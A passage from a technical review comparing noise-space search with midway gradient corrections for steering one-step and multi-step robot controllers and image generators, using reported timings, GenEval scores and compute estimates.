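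The effect may be smaller in one-step image generators trained to make sharp pictures, because their output depends much more on the noise than this controller's does. The controller was trained with an ordinary squared error, so its best output from pure noise is an average that hardly depends on the noise. That average is still a usable plan because the recorded movement determines most of it.

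The equal times also depend on what the program computes besides the generator. Changing the plan directly, with no gradient through the generator, took 9.7 to 13.9 milliseconds. Most of the time therefore went into evaluating the task, the robot's equivalent of the reward model. When this evaluation takes most of the time, the number of generator steps has little effect on the total.

In other robot experiments, steering reduces the one-step controller's speed advantage but does not always eliminate it. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* compares noise search on a one-step controller with gradient guidance on a multi-step one. In its test of large controllers that follow instructions in everyday language, the one-step controller took 0.12 seconds without steering and the multi-step one took 0.40. With steering to avoid an obstacle, they took 0.43 to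 0.48 seconds and about 0.57 seconds, so the one-step controller went from about three times as fast to about a quarter faster. The steered one-step controller also succeeded far more often, in 80 to 86 percent of trials against 50 to 60 percent. The two controllers were trained with different methods, so the number of steps may not explain the difference in success.

On a simpler task, pushing a block, the steered one-step controller took 0.03 seconds and a guided ten-step controller took 0.09. The search was short because it stops soon after it finds a safe movement and starts from the best noises of the previous moment. An image search can't start this way because it has no previous moment. The steered controller also does more computing than its time suggests, since it searches from 8 to 32 noises in parallel. On the harder task, its times varied so much that their standard deviation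 was larger than their average, whereas the guided controller took nearly the same time at every step. The slower but steadier method may therefore suit a robot with a fixed deadline better.

### Comparisons on images

Kasaei and colleagues compared image generators at 50 evaluations each, on a benchmark of prompts with several objects, colours and positions. SD-Turbo with 50 rounds of their noise search scored 0.55. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the multi-step model from the same family, scored 0.37 with 50 steps, and the larger SDXL scored 0.41. But the count covers only forward passes, and the search used about three times as much computation as the plain samplers. Most of the multi-step models also had no steering. One that was steered to keep the prompt's objects from disappearing scored 0.41, but it did not use the rewards from the noise search.

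This comparison shows that using 50 evaluations to steer one step can work better than using them to take 50 unsteered steps. Human raters confirmed the improvement, with SD-Turbo's score for faithfulness to the prompt rising from 0.46 to 0.67. The comparison doesn't show that a noise search beats midway corrections with the same reward.

Huang and colleagues come closer to a fair test of that by comparing noise search, selection and midway corrections on the same flow map, distilled from FLUX Dev, with the same four reward models. The last column adds an estimate for the backward passes, which the reported evaluations appear to leave out.

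| Method | GenEval score | Reported evaluations | Estimated forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.67 | 8 | 8 |
| Noise search (ReNO) | 0.72 | 58 | 158 |
| Best of 32 images | 0.76 | 128 | 128 |
| Midway corrections, short run | 0.77 | 20 | at most 60 |
| Midway corrections, long run | 0.80 | 100 | 200 |

The short run of midway corrections scored higher than the noise search with well under half the compute. Generating 32 images and keeping the best also beat the search, without using gradients. More rounds would not have helped the search, since its score peaked at about 50 rounds and then fell. Huang and colleagues attribute its weakness to having to put all its guidance into the starting noise, with no way to correct the run later.

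How much computing the search used is somewhat uncertain. A total of 58 steps fits 50 one-step rounds and a final run of eight steps, but the paper mentions eight sampling steps for every reward evaluation, which would require about seven times as much computing. Either way, the search did worse than the midway corrections.

The size of the gap depends on the generator. Sabour and colleagues found a similar gap with another flow map distilled from FLUX Dev, but on SANA-Sprint, the method of Holderrieth and colleagues scored only slightly higher than ReNO, though in a third of the time. In all three experiments, the researchers tested a new method of midway correction against noise search as a baseline, so they may have tuned the noise search less carefully. Still, in each experiment, a few evaluations with access to intermediate states steered images at least as well as many rounds of search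 over the starting noise.

### How many steps released models take

A fast image model may still take more than one step. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026) reports that the fast version of Alibaba's image model takes eight steps, while the base model takes 40. Both versions have seven billion parameters and can generate and edit images. The article calls eight steps competitive with other fast distilled models but does not report why Alibaba stopped at eight.

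Alibaba offers the model's weights for download, so anyone who runs it themselves can access the seven intermediate states between its eight steps. Correcting the run at all seven would take at most 24 forward passes, fewer than the base model needs for one unsteered image.
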